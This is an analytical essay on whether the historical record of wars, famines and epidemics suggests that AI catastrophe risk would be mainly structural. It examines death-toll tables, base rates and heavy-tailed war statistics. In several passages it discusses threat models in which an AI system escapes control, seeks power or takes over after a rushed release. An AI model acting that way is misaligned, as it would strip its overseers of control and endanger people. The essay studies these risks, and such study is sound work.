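# Does the history of mass death suggest that AI catastrophe would be structural?

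## What is the argument from historical mass death to structural AI risk?

Researchers who think artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe disagree about how it would happen. Some expect a single culprit, such as an AI system that escapes human control and seizes power, or a terrorist who creates a plague with an AI's help. Others expect companies and governments to race one another, skimping on safety and handing more and more decisions to machines, until they cause a disaster nobody wanted. Defenders of the second view sometimes appeal to history. Wars, famines and epidemics account for the largest death tolls on record, and these defenders say that much of that death resulted more from rivalry and failing institutions than from any one person's plan.

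Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Most deaths in historical mass-death events had mainly structural causes.
2. No lone agent appears among the causes of those events.
3. An AI catastrophe belongs to the same reference class as those events.
4. So most of the risk of AI catastrophe is structural.

A mass-death event is a war, famine, epidemic, atrocity or collapse that kills a very large number of people. Its cause is structural if it lies in incentives, competition or institutions, which can produce harm even when no participant intends it. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) gives the example of overfishing. Each fisher does best by catching as much as possible, even knowing that the stock will soon collapse, because one boat's restraint would change almost nothing. A cause is agential if it lies in the aims and choices of an identifiable person, group or AI system.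 A lone agent is one person, very small group or AI system that could cause mass death without many others cooperating. A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate how often something happens.

A dictator who orders a massacre is an agential cause of it but not a lone agent, since thousands of soldiers and officials have to carry out the order. So even if no lone agent has ever caused mass death, it doesn't follow that most of the deaths had mainly structural causes.

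Each step needs different evidence. Testing the claim about causes of death requires death tolls for a full list of events and a judgment, for each event, about what would have happened with other people in charge. The claim holds only if the deadliest wars and famines would have happened under almost any ruler. One good counterexample would disprove the claim about lone agents, but the lack of one means little until we know how many people tried and with what means. Whether AI belongs with the historical cases depends on whether the mechanisms that made past disasters so deadly recur with AI, and whether AI introduces any that have no past equivalent. Scholars also disagree about which reference class to use.

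The argument also needs a premise linking deaths to risk, because its opening premise counts deaths and its conclusion is about "most of the risk." That phrase could mean most of the expected deaths or most of the probability that some catastrophe occurs. The two can differ if one kind of cause produces a single enormous event and another produces many smaller ones. Also, not every catastrophe is existential, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyzes how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, treats severe disruption as a weaker claim than extinction or another permanent endpoint. Humanity survived every mass-death event in its history, so the record bears directly only on disasters that leave survivors.

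### An argument assembled from several writers

Nobody seems to have published all four steps in one place. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, comes closest to stating the historical half. Steinhardt counted the events that killed the largest shares of humanity and found wars, famines and epidemics at the top. Matthew White, who ranked history's hundred worst atrocities, made a similar point when he said that "chaos is deadlier than tyranny" in *Encyclopedia of evil*, an interview with The Christian Science Monitor.

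Steinhardt looks for properties that AI shares with past drivers of catastrophe. He finds that AI can copy itself, as a pathogen does, and that AI systems may coordinate and seek power, as conquering groups of humans do. He adds that AI could cause economic unrest and then political turmoil, which is a structural route to catastrophe. But he does not conclude that AI risk is structural, and his comparison with conquerors gives at least as much reason to worry about AI systems as agents, so someone could accept his whole count and come away more worried about a hostile AI.

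Other writers use historical cases as analogies for particular AI risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) pairs each of six AI risks with one precedent. It pairs sudden loss of control to a single AI with the Chilean military coup of 1973, and gradual loss of control through many interacting systems with the "Flash Crash" of May 2010. In that crash, automated trading helped to wipe almost $1 trillion off American share values before prices rebounded, all within half an hour. These precedents illustrate mechanisms but don't show how common they are, and Chin assigns no probabilities. The coup is also an awkward analogy for an AI acting alone, because it required an army. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay of January 2026, likewise collects past harms that resemble feared failures of superintelligent AI, to show that such fears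 reflect recurring patterns. Neither work estimates what share of past deaths had structural causes.

The AI half of the argument has a clearer origin. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), an essay by two political scientists, brought the category of structural risk into the discussion of AI.

### Misuse, accident, misalignment and structure

When Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe wrote, most discussions divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, most clearly with malice, as when someone fakes a video to disrupt an election. Accidents meant harm from AI systems behaving in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus attention on the last step in a causal chain that is often much longer.

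Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the First World War as their historical example. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking railway timetables forced European governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, which helped to start and widen a war that came largely from defensive moves and uncertainty. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians and political scientists still argue over how much the railways mattered, but they need the case only to show that a technology can do harm in this way. They also say that historians and social scientists belong in AI policy, because so many of them study how wars and other bad outcomes come about without anyone necessarily intending them. The historical argument starts from this point, though they never estimate how many bad outcomes came about this way.

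They distinguish structure from agency by asking whether the risk would fall if one agent behaved differently. Taking away a malicious user's access, or making an engineer more careful, reduces the danger from misuse or accident. But in many situations, they argue, the level of risk would stay much the same if any one agent changed their behaviour. Similarly, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

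AI can change the situation that decision-makers face, and existing pressures can shape AI. If AI let one state track another's missiles and submarines, the second state might feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. The 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian was an accident with structural causes. The car's sensors had detected the pedestrian early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt they had to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit.

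*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a later Google DeepMind paper co-authored by Dafoe, splits the old accident category into misalignment and mistakes. Misalignment, in the broad sense, means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. The DeepMind definition is that the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. A mistake is harm that the system did not know it would cause. Structural risks come from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented them. Shah and colleagues warn that these categories overlap and do not cover every risk.

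The overlap is a problem for the argument from history. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post written in collaboration with the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, treats structure mainly as a way of looking at risk. Anyone who studies the incentives behind a risk will find structural factors, even in misuse and accidents, so on this reading it makes no sense to ask what proportion of existential risk is structural. We could define a category of risks in which structural causes matter most, but its edges would be vague, and in a later comment the post's author doubted that "mostly" had a clear meaning here. If that is right, "most AI catastrophe risk is structural" is ill-defined, and so is the matching claim about historical deaths. It is still useful to ask whether replacing one person would have prevented a famine, because the answer can be yes or no, whereas nearly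 every famine has structural causes.

### Krueger's claim and the dispute over blame

The AI researcher David Krueger (2023) gives the boldest version of the conclusion in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. He thinks "the large majority" of existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change". He expects companies to deploy AI recklessly, without accounting for the harm to others, because he takes this to be the default for any unregulated technology with large side effects. In his view, almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept a little existential risk for a large personal benefit. His claim is the same as the fourth step of the argument, but he doesn't base it on a count of past deaths.

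Krueger also warned that "structural" does not mean "not caused by out-of-control AI". Suppose a company, afraid of losing to a rival, releases a system it has barely tested, and the system takes over. The immediate cause is agential, a misaligned AI pursuing its own aims, but the underlying cause is the race between the companies. The whole episode can be called structural in Krueger's usage, but under the DeepMind definition it is at least partly misalignment, because aligning that one system would have averted the disaster, though perhaps only until the next company's release.

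So anyone comparing AI with history has to trace causes equally far back in both. If the takeover counts as structural because of the race, then a tyrant's massacre should also count as structural if institutional breakdown brought the tyrant to power. Tracing history to its deep causes and AI only to its immediate ones, or the reverse, would settle the answer before anyone looked at the evidence.

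Krueger objected to the word "accident" partly because it excuses developers. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind paper, replied that for a deployed product the word suggests the developer is at fault. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. To Shah, "structural" suggests that the fault lay in the arrangement and not with any particular person or organisation. Krueger called this a good point and accepted that there was a rhetorical case against the structural framing. He still thought that framing was often more accurate, because talk of accidents leads people to think that developers need only be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

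Both seem partly right. Whether a cause is structural depends on what would have happened otherwise, which is a separate question from whether someone deserves blame. The Uber engineers worked under pressure and also made a choice. A historian can likewise hold that a war had mainly structural causes without excusing the ministers who started it.

In another exchange under the post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes described a scenario in which two countries each tell a powerful AI to win a war and the crossfire kills everyone. He would call this neither an accident nor misuse, because both AIs did what their side asked and neither side need have been villainous. Byrnes still thought that most scenarios sort fairly cleanly by whether the designers wanted what the system did, and that a power-seeking AI killing everyone is clearly something they would not have wanted.

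### Base rates and reference classes

People turn to history partly because they have nothing better to go on. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI kills off humanity, and the figures insiders quote are best guesses. A base rate, which is how often something has happened in a chosen set of past cases, at least gives a starting estimate that does not depend on how vivid a story is.

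Suppose a family wants to know whether a builder will finish its new kitchen on time. It could study the builder's schedule, or it could ask twenty neighbours who have had kitchens put in. If fourteen of those twenty jobs ran late, the base rate of lateness is 70 percent, and the twenty jobs are the reference class. The builder's own last ten jobs are a different reference class and might give a base rate of 30 percent. The family can't decide which class to use from the percentages alone.

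The argument about AI uses a slightly different number, because it concerns what kind of cause a catastrophe would have if one occurred, not how likely one is. In the kitchen case, the family would sort the fourteen late jobs by reason. If ten waited on a supplier and four had a careless builder, suppliers account for 10/14 of the delays, about 71 percent. That figure doesn't depend on how common late kitchens are. It also leaves out any cause that none of the neighbours could have met, such as a permit rule that came into force last week.

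### Common, largest or only

Three conclusions tend to run together in this debate, and they need very different amounts of evidence.

The mildest claim is that structural causes are common in AI risk. Few people deny this, even among those who most fear a rogue AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how competitive pressure can undercut safety research and so raise the chance that people lose control of a powerful system. A few good historical cases are enough to make this kind of cause plausible.

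A stronger claim is that structural causes make up the largest share of the risk, or more than half of it. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, holds something like this view in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). He put the chance that humanity goes extinct after losing control of one of the first highly general AI systems at about 35 percent, and added a further 50 percent for a gradual process in which automated industries stop serving people. On those figures, the gradual route accounts for 50/85 of the risk, or 59 percent. The other 41 percent is still substantial. Even the gradual route involves people's choices, since Critch expects between 1 and 10 percent of people to willingly tolerate the replacement of humanity and to gain power as it proceeds.

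*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, by Clarke, ac and jonasschuett (2021; two of the three names are forum usernames), does not suggest that experts already agreed with Krueger. In August 2020, it asked 75 AI safety and governance researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among possible scenarios. Each of the five named scenarios, which included a war made possible by AI, deliberate misuse and a single hostile superintelligence, got a median of between 10 and 12.5 percent. The median respondent gave a total of 50 percent to the three scenarios in which misaligned systems take control of the future. Respondents disagreed widely and rated their own confidence at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The survey is old, and its options describe events more than causes, so a race between companies could lie behind any of them.

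The most extreme conclusion is that agential causes are negligible, so people can stop worrying about rogue systems and lone terrorists. Hardly anyone defends this outright. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* comes closest. It treats extinction by a rogue AI as hypothetical and lists checkpoints that would show when the risk deserved priority. But it argues only for waiting, and its argument does not rest on the history of wars and famines.

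That history includes too few events to support so strong a claim anyway. Steinhardt lists seventeen events that each killed at least 1 percent of humanity in under a decade. Even if no lone agent caused any of them, the events were independent, and AI catastrophes come from the same distribution, the record is compatible with lone agents causing nearly one catastrophe in six. If lone agents caused a share *p* of such events, the chance of finding none in seventeen would be (1 − *p*)¹⁷, which drops below 5 percent only once *p* passes about 16 percent. This calculation leaves aside whether AI gives a lone agent powers that none had before.

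## Which events have killed the largest shares of humanity?

The argument starts with a list of the deadliest events in history, and Steinhardt's is the most useful for this purpose. He wrote a script that collected death tolls from Wikipedia's lists of wars, forced labour, famines, epidemics and natural disasters, then divided each toll by the number of people alive when the event began. He also considered technological disasters, but their tolls were much smaller.

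In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt defines a catastrophe as an event that killed at least 0.1 percent of humanity, which today would mean about 8 million people. He counts 85 catastrophes: 33 wars, 28 famines, 15 epidemics, 6 cases of forced labour and 3 natural disasters. His stricter list, with a 1 percent threshold and a ten-year limit, has 5 wars, 8 famines and 4 epidemics, 17 events in all. The full table in *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, a draft of the same essay, also has 17 events but labels 4 of them wars and 5 epidemics.

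| Event | Years | Deaths (millions) | Share of humanity | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death | 1346–1353 | 122 | 27.2% | Epidemic |
| Plague of Justinian | 541–549 | 39 | 14.9% | Epidemic |
| An Lushan Rebellion (China) | 755–763 | 13 | 4.6% | War |
| World War II | 1939–1945 | 70 | 3.1% | War |
| Spanish flu | 1918–1920 | 41 | 2.2% | Epidemic |
| Cocoliztli epidemic (Mexico) | 1545–1548 | 9 | 1.7% | Epidemic |
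| Great Famine (Europe) | 1315–1317 | 8 | 1.7% | Famine |
| Deccan famine (India) | 1630–1632 | 7 | 1.4% | Famine |
| Chinese famine | 1333–1337 | 6 | 1.3% | Famine |
| Famines in east-central China | 1907–1911 | 22 | 1.3% | Famine |
| Smallpox in Mexico | 1519–1520 | 6 | 1.3% | Epidemic |
| Great Bengal famine | 1769–1773 | 10 | 1.2% | Famine |
| Famine in India, China, Brazil and elsewhere | 1876–1879 | 17 | 1.2% | Famine |
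| Chalisa famine (India) | 1783–1784 | 11 | 1.2% | Famine |
| Doji bara famine (India) | 1789–1793 | 11 | 1.2% | Famine |
| World War I | 1914–1918 | 20 | 1.1% | War |
| Qin's wars of unification (China) | 230–221 BCE | 2 | 1.0% | War |

### Two percent a year

Eleven of the 17 events began after 1500. Over roughly 520 years, that is a rate of 2.1 percent a year, or about two per century. The looser list has 51 events since 1500, around one a decade.

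Steinhardt starts from 1500 because earlier records are thin. The six earlier events are spread over more than 1,700 years, a rate of about 0.35 percent a year. The rate after 1500 is six times as high, so either the world became that much more dangerous or historians are missing most of the earlier disasters. Steinhardt thinks much of the rise comes from better reporting, because the rise appears in every category, including famines, which better technology should have made rarer. The table supports this explanation, since all six early events struck China, Europe or the lands around the Mediterranean, where officials and chroniclers left written records.

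Using 2 percent as a forecast also assumes that the rate still holds. For the looser list, two statistical tests found no sign that the rate changed between 1500 and 1900. The strict list has no events after 1945. At a constant 2.1 percent a year, eighty years would pass without one about 18 percent of the time by chance, so the gap doesn't show that the world has become safer.

The evidence that famines have become rarer is stronger. The looser list has nine in the first half of the twentieth century and one in the second, which Steinhardt credits to improvements in producing and storing food. Six of the 11 events on the strict list since 1500 were famines, so if famines on that scale are over, the remaining five imply a rate of about 1 percent a year. Steinhardt also asks whether the rate should be measured against economic growth instead of years. World economic output has doubled as many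 times since 1900 as it did between the year 0 and 1900, so if catastrophes kept pace with growth, each recent decade should have had far more of them, but he doesn't see that in the data.

### How firm are the death tolls?

Steinhardt admits that many of the numbers rely on guesswork, and the largest, for the Black Death, is among the least certain. Our World in Data's *What were the death tolls from pandemics in history?* (2023) puts the Black Death's toll in Europe at about 50 million, or 50 to 60 percent of Europeans, and gives no worldwide total because no comprehensive estimate exists. Steinhardt's figure of 122 million therefore implies some 70 million deaths outside Europe, many of them in places with almost no records.

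*What was the deadliest natural catastrophe?* (Fabiano, 2023) adds up deaths by region and reaches a lower total, 10 percent of humanity against Steinhardt's 27. The deaths of a third of Europeans account for 5.5 percent. Comparable losses in the Middle East and North Africa would add 1.5 percent, and China would add another 3 percent if its death rate was half of Europe's. The total may be a little low, since recent historians put European losses well above a third. *Impacts of demographic catastrophes* (2013) gives 19.7 percent.

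Steinhardt puts the share of people killed by the Plague of Justinian at 14.9 percent and Fabiano puts it at 0.6 to 4.4 percent, but they divide by different populations. Steinhardt divides by the 261 million people alive in 541, while Fabiano gets this range by dividing by everyone born during the two centuries in which the plague kept returning, about 4.5 billion people. Dividing Steinhardt's 39 million deaths by 4.5 billion would give less than 1 percent. It is fairer to compare Steinhardt's figure with the 4 percent from another of Fabiano's calculations, a deliberate overestimate in which plague kills 20 percent of people across a fifth of the world.

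The An Lushan Rebellion, a revolt against China's Tang dynasty, killed 13 million people by Steinhardt's figures, while *No stagnation in the growth of population* (2013) gives a maximum of 36 million. The higher toll would have been about 15 percent of humanity.

Estimates of the Spanish flu's death toll fall on both sides of the 1 percent line. *History's Seven Deadliest Plagues*, from the vaccine alliance Gavi, gives 50 to 100 million deaths, as does Our World in Data. Fabiano prefers a 2018 estimate of 17.5 million, or 0.9 percent of humanity, which would take the flu off the list. He traces the figure of 100 million to a paper that added up death tolls from around the world, got about 50 million, and then suggested, without giving a reason, that the true toll might be twice as high.

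The estimate of 22 million deaths in east-central China looks even less reliable. The two provinces at the centre of the 1906–1907 famine had about 42 million inhabitants in 1911, so a toll that size would equal about half their population. It isn't clear how anyone calculated it. In December 1906, a few months into the famine, the Shanghai newspaper *Shen Bao* counted 23,300 dead in sixteen counties.

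These disagreements can change which type of disaster killed the most people. By Steinhardt's figures, the 17 events killed 414 million people: 217 million in epidemics (52 percent), 105 million in wars and 92 million in famines. If instead the Black Death killed 10 percent of humanity, the Plague of Justinian killed 4 percent, and the Spanish flu falls below the threshold for inclusion, epidemic deaths drop to about 70 million, or 26 percent of the new total, and war becomes the deadliest category.

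### What counts as one event

Ancient events rank higher when deaths are measured as a share of humanity. Qin's wars are on the list with 2 million deaths. Our World in Data estimates around 27 million excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic by November 2023, but that is far too small a share of today's roughly 8 billion people to make the list.

Other datasets use absolute numbers. Our World in Data's *Famines and the deaths in them* (2025) includes any famine that killed at least 100,000 people, whatever the size of the population, because researchers know too little about how famines changed death rates. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) includes the 565 conflicts since the year 1 with more than 3,000 casualties. Shares of humanity suit a question about threats to humanity as a whole, but they give a death in 2020 less weight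 than one in 221 BCE, even though it matters no less.

The ten-year limit has a larger effect, because it removes several of the worst wars. An older table in Steinhardt's draft includes four slower events:

- the Mongol conquests, with 41 million deaths over two centuries (9.3 percent of humanity)
- the European colonisation of the Americas, with 26 million (5.2 percent)
- the fall of China's Ming dynasty and the rise of the Qing, with 25 million (4.7 percent)
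- the Taiping Rebellion, a Chinese civil war of 1850–1864, with 28 million (2.2 percent)

Steinhardt labels all four as wars. Adding them to the strict list would raise war deaths from 105 million to 225 million, slightly more than the epidemics. The scientist Vaclav Smil writes in *The Mega-Wars That Shaped World History* that deliberate violence has killed more people than natural catastrophes and disease combined. On Steinhardt's strict list, epidemics killed more people than wars did, but a list with the slow wars and Fabiano's lower plague figures would show far more deaths from violence than from disease.

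It isn't obvious that two centuries of conquest should count as one event. For the Americas, Steinhardt's strict list includes two Mexican epidemics, which together killed 15 million people. Our World in Data treats the century after Columbus as a single event with 48 million deaths. That figure is the estimated fall in the Native American population, from 54 million to 5.6 million, so it includes deaths from war and slavery as well as disease. *Chris Brierley*, a page of radio coverage from The World, puts the loss at 10 percent of humanity and ranks it as the largest mortality event ever by share, which is right only if the Black Death killed less than 10 percent.

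Overlapping events can be counted twice. Steinhardt's list of 85 catastrophes includes the Taiping Rebellion once as a war and again as a famine, combined with the drought and hunger of the same years. Cirillo and Taleb also complain that war tolls are inconsistent, because historians include famine deaths for some events, such as the siege of Jerusalem, but count only direct military victims for others.

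Steinhardt left out Wikipedia's list of genocides to avoid counting victims twice, since many genocides took place during wars whose tolls already included those deaths. Holocaust victims are therefore counted in the same row as soldiers killed in battle, under the label "war". That label doesn't show whether the deaths came from rivalry between states or from a leader's plan to murder a people. Showing this would require dividing up the deaths within each war, not just adding genocides as separate events.

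The 1 percent threshold also excludes the Great Chinese Famine of 1959–1961, which followed Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward. Steinhardt's older table lists 29 million deaths from the famine, or 0.98 percent of humanity, so another million would have put it on the strict list. The omission is awkward for an argument about structural causes, because this is among the famines that people most readily blame on a leader.

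### Disasters that feed one another

Many of these events helped to cause others. In the main theory of the Black Death that Steinhardt describes, a changing climate in Asia pushed rodents out of the mountains into more populated areas. Famine in a cooling Europe then weakened people, making the disease more likely to kill them. The plague may have cooled the climate further, because forests grew back on abandoned land and absorbed carbon.

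Unrest over famine helped start the Taiping Rebellion, and drought, hunger and disease caused many of the deaths that followed. The 1918 flu reached Bombay on ships bringing soldiers home from the First World War, and Gavi reports that it killed as many as 18.5 million people in South Asia by the end of the year. The World Peace Foundation's *Table of Historic Famines, 1870-2024* (2025) lists drought, colonial exploitation and the failure of relief as causes of the Indian famine of 1876–1878, which killed 6.1 million people.

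Steinhardt concludes that preventing catastrophes means dealing with "systemic upstream causes" as well as immediate ones. This gives the structural argument only limited support, because an event can have many causes without those causes being mainly structural. Besides incentives and institutions, the causes may include a drought or a ruler's decision.

### Where epidemics belong

Steinhardt groups epidemics with invasive species, since both involve organisms that copy themselves and meet little resistance. Wars go in a separate group, with other struggles between people for land, resources or power. Epidemics aren't agential the way massacres are, because bacteria have no aims. They also don't arise from incentives, competition or institutions the way arms races do.

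One could still call epidemics structural because trade, crowding, poverty and troop movements determine how far a disease spreads. This argument is more convincing for recent epidemics. In the fourteenth century nobody knew that a bacterium caused the plague or that fleas carried it, so it is hard to say which institution failed. According to Our World in Data, drugs and international funding have recently prevented around 1.5 million HIV deaths a year, so the death toll from HIV depends on what institutions do. The Mexican epidemics differ from both because they came with a conquest that particular people chose to undertake.

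The argument's first step, that most deaths had structural causes, can depend on how epidemics are classified. Suppose, generously, that every war and famine on the strict list had mainly structural causes. If epidemics are left out, the structural share of deaths is 100 percent. If they are included as neither structural nor agential, the share drops to 197/414, or 48 percent, and the claim is false. With the lower plague figures, the share is 197/267, or 74 percent, and the claim holds. If epidemics count as structural, they make up 52 percent of the deaths on Steinhardt's figures, so the claim would be true even if every war and famine had agential causes.

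A claim that could be true whatever caused the wars and famines is not evidence about the role of rivalry or bad government. It makes more sense to keep epidemics separate and study the causes of wars and famines directly.

### The missing technological catastrophe

Steinhardt found that none of the many technologies people have invented had itself caused a catastrophe on the scale of those on his strict list. He concluded only that being new and technological is not enough to put something far above the base rate, so he looked for more specific features that AI shares with past causes of mass death.

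Steinhardt writes that technology was not a "direct culprit" in most human catastrophes. That seems fair, but the finding depends partly on how he sorted the deaths. Someone killed by a bomber in 1943 counts under "war", and someone who died of smallpox in Mexico counts under "epidemic", although European ships had brought the disease across the Atlantic. His claim doesn't rule out that technology made many of these catastrophes worse.

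No list of the deadliest events could include a technology that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to record it. Several writers have argued that this makes the past look safer than it was. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that it does not bias risk estimates in this way.

Even if Thomas is right, very few technologies provide a real test, because most, like the plough and the telegraph, could hardly have killed 1 percent of humanity in a decade by themselves. Nuclear weapons might, and Steinhardt notes that a large nuclear war could break the pattern, but these weapons have existed only since 1945.

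## What can be inferred when a few events cause most of the deaths?

By Steinhardt's figures, the 17 deadliest fast catastrophes killed 414 million people, and two of them, the Black Death and the Second World War, account for 46 percent of those deaths. Deaths in modern wars are about as concentrated. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, 2016) covers 662 wars between 1816 and 2007, with 40.2 million deaths in total. The database it uses, Correlates of War, records 16.6 million battle deaths in the Second World War, or about 41 percent of that total.

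When rare, very large events make up much of a total, statisticians say the distribution has a heavy tail. Averages, trends and shares then depend on a handful of cases, and the next big event could change any of them. This makes it harder to argue from what caused most deaths.

### How a power law works

The usual model for such a tail is a power law. Above some minimum size x_min, the probability that an event kills more than x people is

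P(X > x) = (x_min / x)^α

where α is the tail exponent. If α is 2, events ten times as large are a hundred times as rare. If α is 1, they are ten times as rare, and if α is 0.5, only about three times. A lower α means a heavier tail.

We can see how α affects the mean by sorting events into bands, each covering sizes twice as large as the band below. Going up one band doubles the deaths per event and multiplies the number of events by 2^(−α), so the total deaths in the band change by a factor of 2^(1−α). With α at 2, each band adds half as many deaths as the one below, and the total stays finite. With α at 1, every band adds the same number, and with α less than 1, each band adds more than the last. So when α is 1 or less and nothing limits the size of events, the mean is infinite. In practice, the average of the recorded events never settles and jumps whenever an event exceeds all earlier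 ones.

The variance depends on squared sizes, so it is finite only when α is above 2. When α is between 1 and 2, the mean is still finite, but a sample average approaches it slowly. Terrorist attacks fall in this range. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti cite an analysis of attacks from 1968 to 2005 that implies an α of about 1.4 to 1.5.

Wars have heavier tails than that. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset (2019) estimates an α of 0.53 for interstate wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. (The paper prints 1.53. Like many papers, it describes the probability of a given size instead of the probability of exceeding it, which makes the number larger by 1.) At 0.53, a war ten times as deadly is only 3.4 times as rare. Clauset gives a comparison with height. If Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, about 180 million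 people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

A heavy tail doesn't show that the causes were structural. Chatterjee and Chakrabarti find an α between 0.54 and 0.64 for three sets of conflicts and between 0.48 and 0.81 for natural disasters, including earthquakes and storms. They suggest that similar mechanisms may lie behind both. But if wars and earthquakes have the same kind of tail, we can't tell from its shape whether rivalry, a tyrant or geology was responsible.

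For wars, escalation is a more specific explanation of how the tail arises. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) divided each year's battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 by the previous year's. Deaths sometimes rose tenfold or even a hundredfold within a year, about as often as they fell by the same factor. A few rises in a row turn a small war into a huge one. Models without escalation could not produce wars as large as the real ones.

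The median war between states since 1823 killed 7,900 people in battle, about one two-thousandth as many as the Second World War. To explain most war deaths, one therefore has to explain why a few wars grow, as well as why wars start. Clauset and colleagues deliberately left out the reasons for fighting, so their result is consistent with both a spiral of rivalry and a leader who refuses to stop.

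### Two thousand years of war

In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb applied the mathematics of heavy tails to a much longer record. Most of its 565 events are wars, but the record also includes the violence of Stalin's and Mao's regimes against their own citizens. To compare events from different centuries, Cirillo and Taleb rescaled each death toll to the 2015 world population of 7.2 billion. An event that killed 1 percent of humanity in the year 800 therefore counts as 72 million deaths.

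The rescaled tolls look like a distribution with an infinite mean. That can't be literally true, since no war can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb handle the limit by stretching the scale. If Y is the rescaled toll, L the smallest toll under study and H the world population, they define

Z = L − H log((H − Y) / (H − L))

This transformation changes the toll of any war on record very little. With L at 145,000, a toll of 100 million becomes 100.7 million. A toll of 3.6 billion, half of humanity, becomes 5.0 billion, and a toll of all humanity becomes infinite. Z has no upper limit, so standard methods for extreme events work on it, and the results can be converted back into real deaths.

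They fitted a curve with a power-law tail to the events above a threshold. The estimated α is about 0.63 for Z. For the original, unscaled tolls, it is about 0.67, based on the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths. Old death tolls are unreliable (they give a range of 8 to 36 million for the An Lushan Rebellion), so they repeated the estimate on 100,000 samples with up to a tenth of the large events removed, and on another 100,000 samples drawn at random from the list. α stayed below 1 in more than 99 percent of the samples. The finding that the tail is very heavy is therefore much more reliable than most of the individual tolls.

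Converting back gives what Cirillo and Taleb call the shadow mean, the average toll implied by the fitted curve, including enormous wars that have never happened. For events above 145,000 rescaled deaths, the ordinary average is 17.7 million and the shadow mean is 36.9 million. They estimate that the shadow mean is at least 1.5 times the ordinary average, with the exact ratio depending on the threshold and the scaling. The ordinary average is too low because most samples from a heavy-tailed distribution don't include the rarest and largest events.

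The size of the underestimate is less certain. The worst case in the data, the wars of China's Three Kingdoms period, killed about 19 percent of humanity. The shadow mean depends on the assumption that the same curve continues from 19 percent to 100 percent, which no data can test.

Cirillo and Taleb also looked for a trend. If large wars break out at random and at a constant rate, the gaps between them should follow an exponential distribution, the length of one gap should not predict the next, and equal periods should be equally likely to contain a war. Events since 1500 were consistent with all three predictions. Wars with at least 5 million unscaled deaths came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps typically differed from that average by 114 years. Six or seven decades without such a war are therefore weak evidence that anything has changed.

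### Luck or peace?

This conclusion challenges the psychologist Steven Pinker's claim, in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), that there has been a "long peace" among great powers and developed states since 1945. In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to an earlier essay by Taleb, Pinker says the long peace is a fact about the past and was never a forecast. He agrees that wars have heavy tails and that nobody can rule out a catastrophic one. But he doubts that the peace was luck, because wars between great powers dropped almost to zero and conscription, military spending as a share of the economy, territorial conquest and planning for war against other developed states all declined too. He adds that war could have become less likely while the worst possible war became more destructive.

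The two sides are partly counting different things. Cirillo and Taleb include every large war anywhere. The worldwide rate could stay constant while large wars became rarer in Europe and more common elsewhere, a possibility Clauset also raises.

Clauset's study, first published in 2018, comes closer to a direct test because it covers only wars between states. It uses 95 of them, from 1823 to 2003, and Clauset counts a war as large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, one every 6.2 years on average. Only five began between 1940 and 2003, one every 12.8 years. To see whether chance could explain the difference, Clauset kept the real starting dates and gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical list, repeating this many times. About 62 percent of these simulated histories contained a 64-year stretch with five or fewer large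 wars. On this model, the postwar pattern would have to last about another hundred years before it became statistically distinguishable from chance.

Clauset draws a conclusion from this that supports the structural argument. He writes that human agency shapes particular wars, while the international system limits how much individuals or coalitions can change the long-run pattern (quoted in University of Colorado Boulder, 2018). The inference seems too quick, because the long-run pattern would look just as constant if reckless leaders came to power at random and at a steady rate, and each started wars that someone else would have avoided.

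Because there are so few large wars, failing to detect a change is also weak evidence that nothing changed. The *Hemoclysm Working Paper* points out that Clauset and the political scientist Bear Braumoeller both treated tests that failed to reject continuity as evidence for it, and it contrasts them with two studies that searched for a break. One of these, *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020), modelled wars of all sizes instead of only the largest and found 1950 to be the most likely date of a change for the better.

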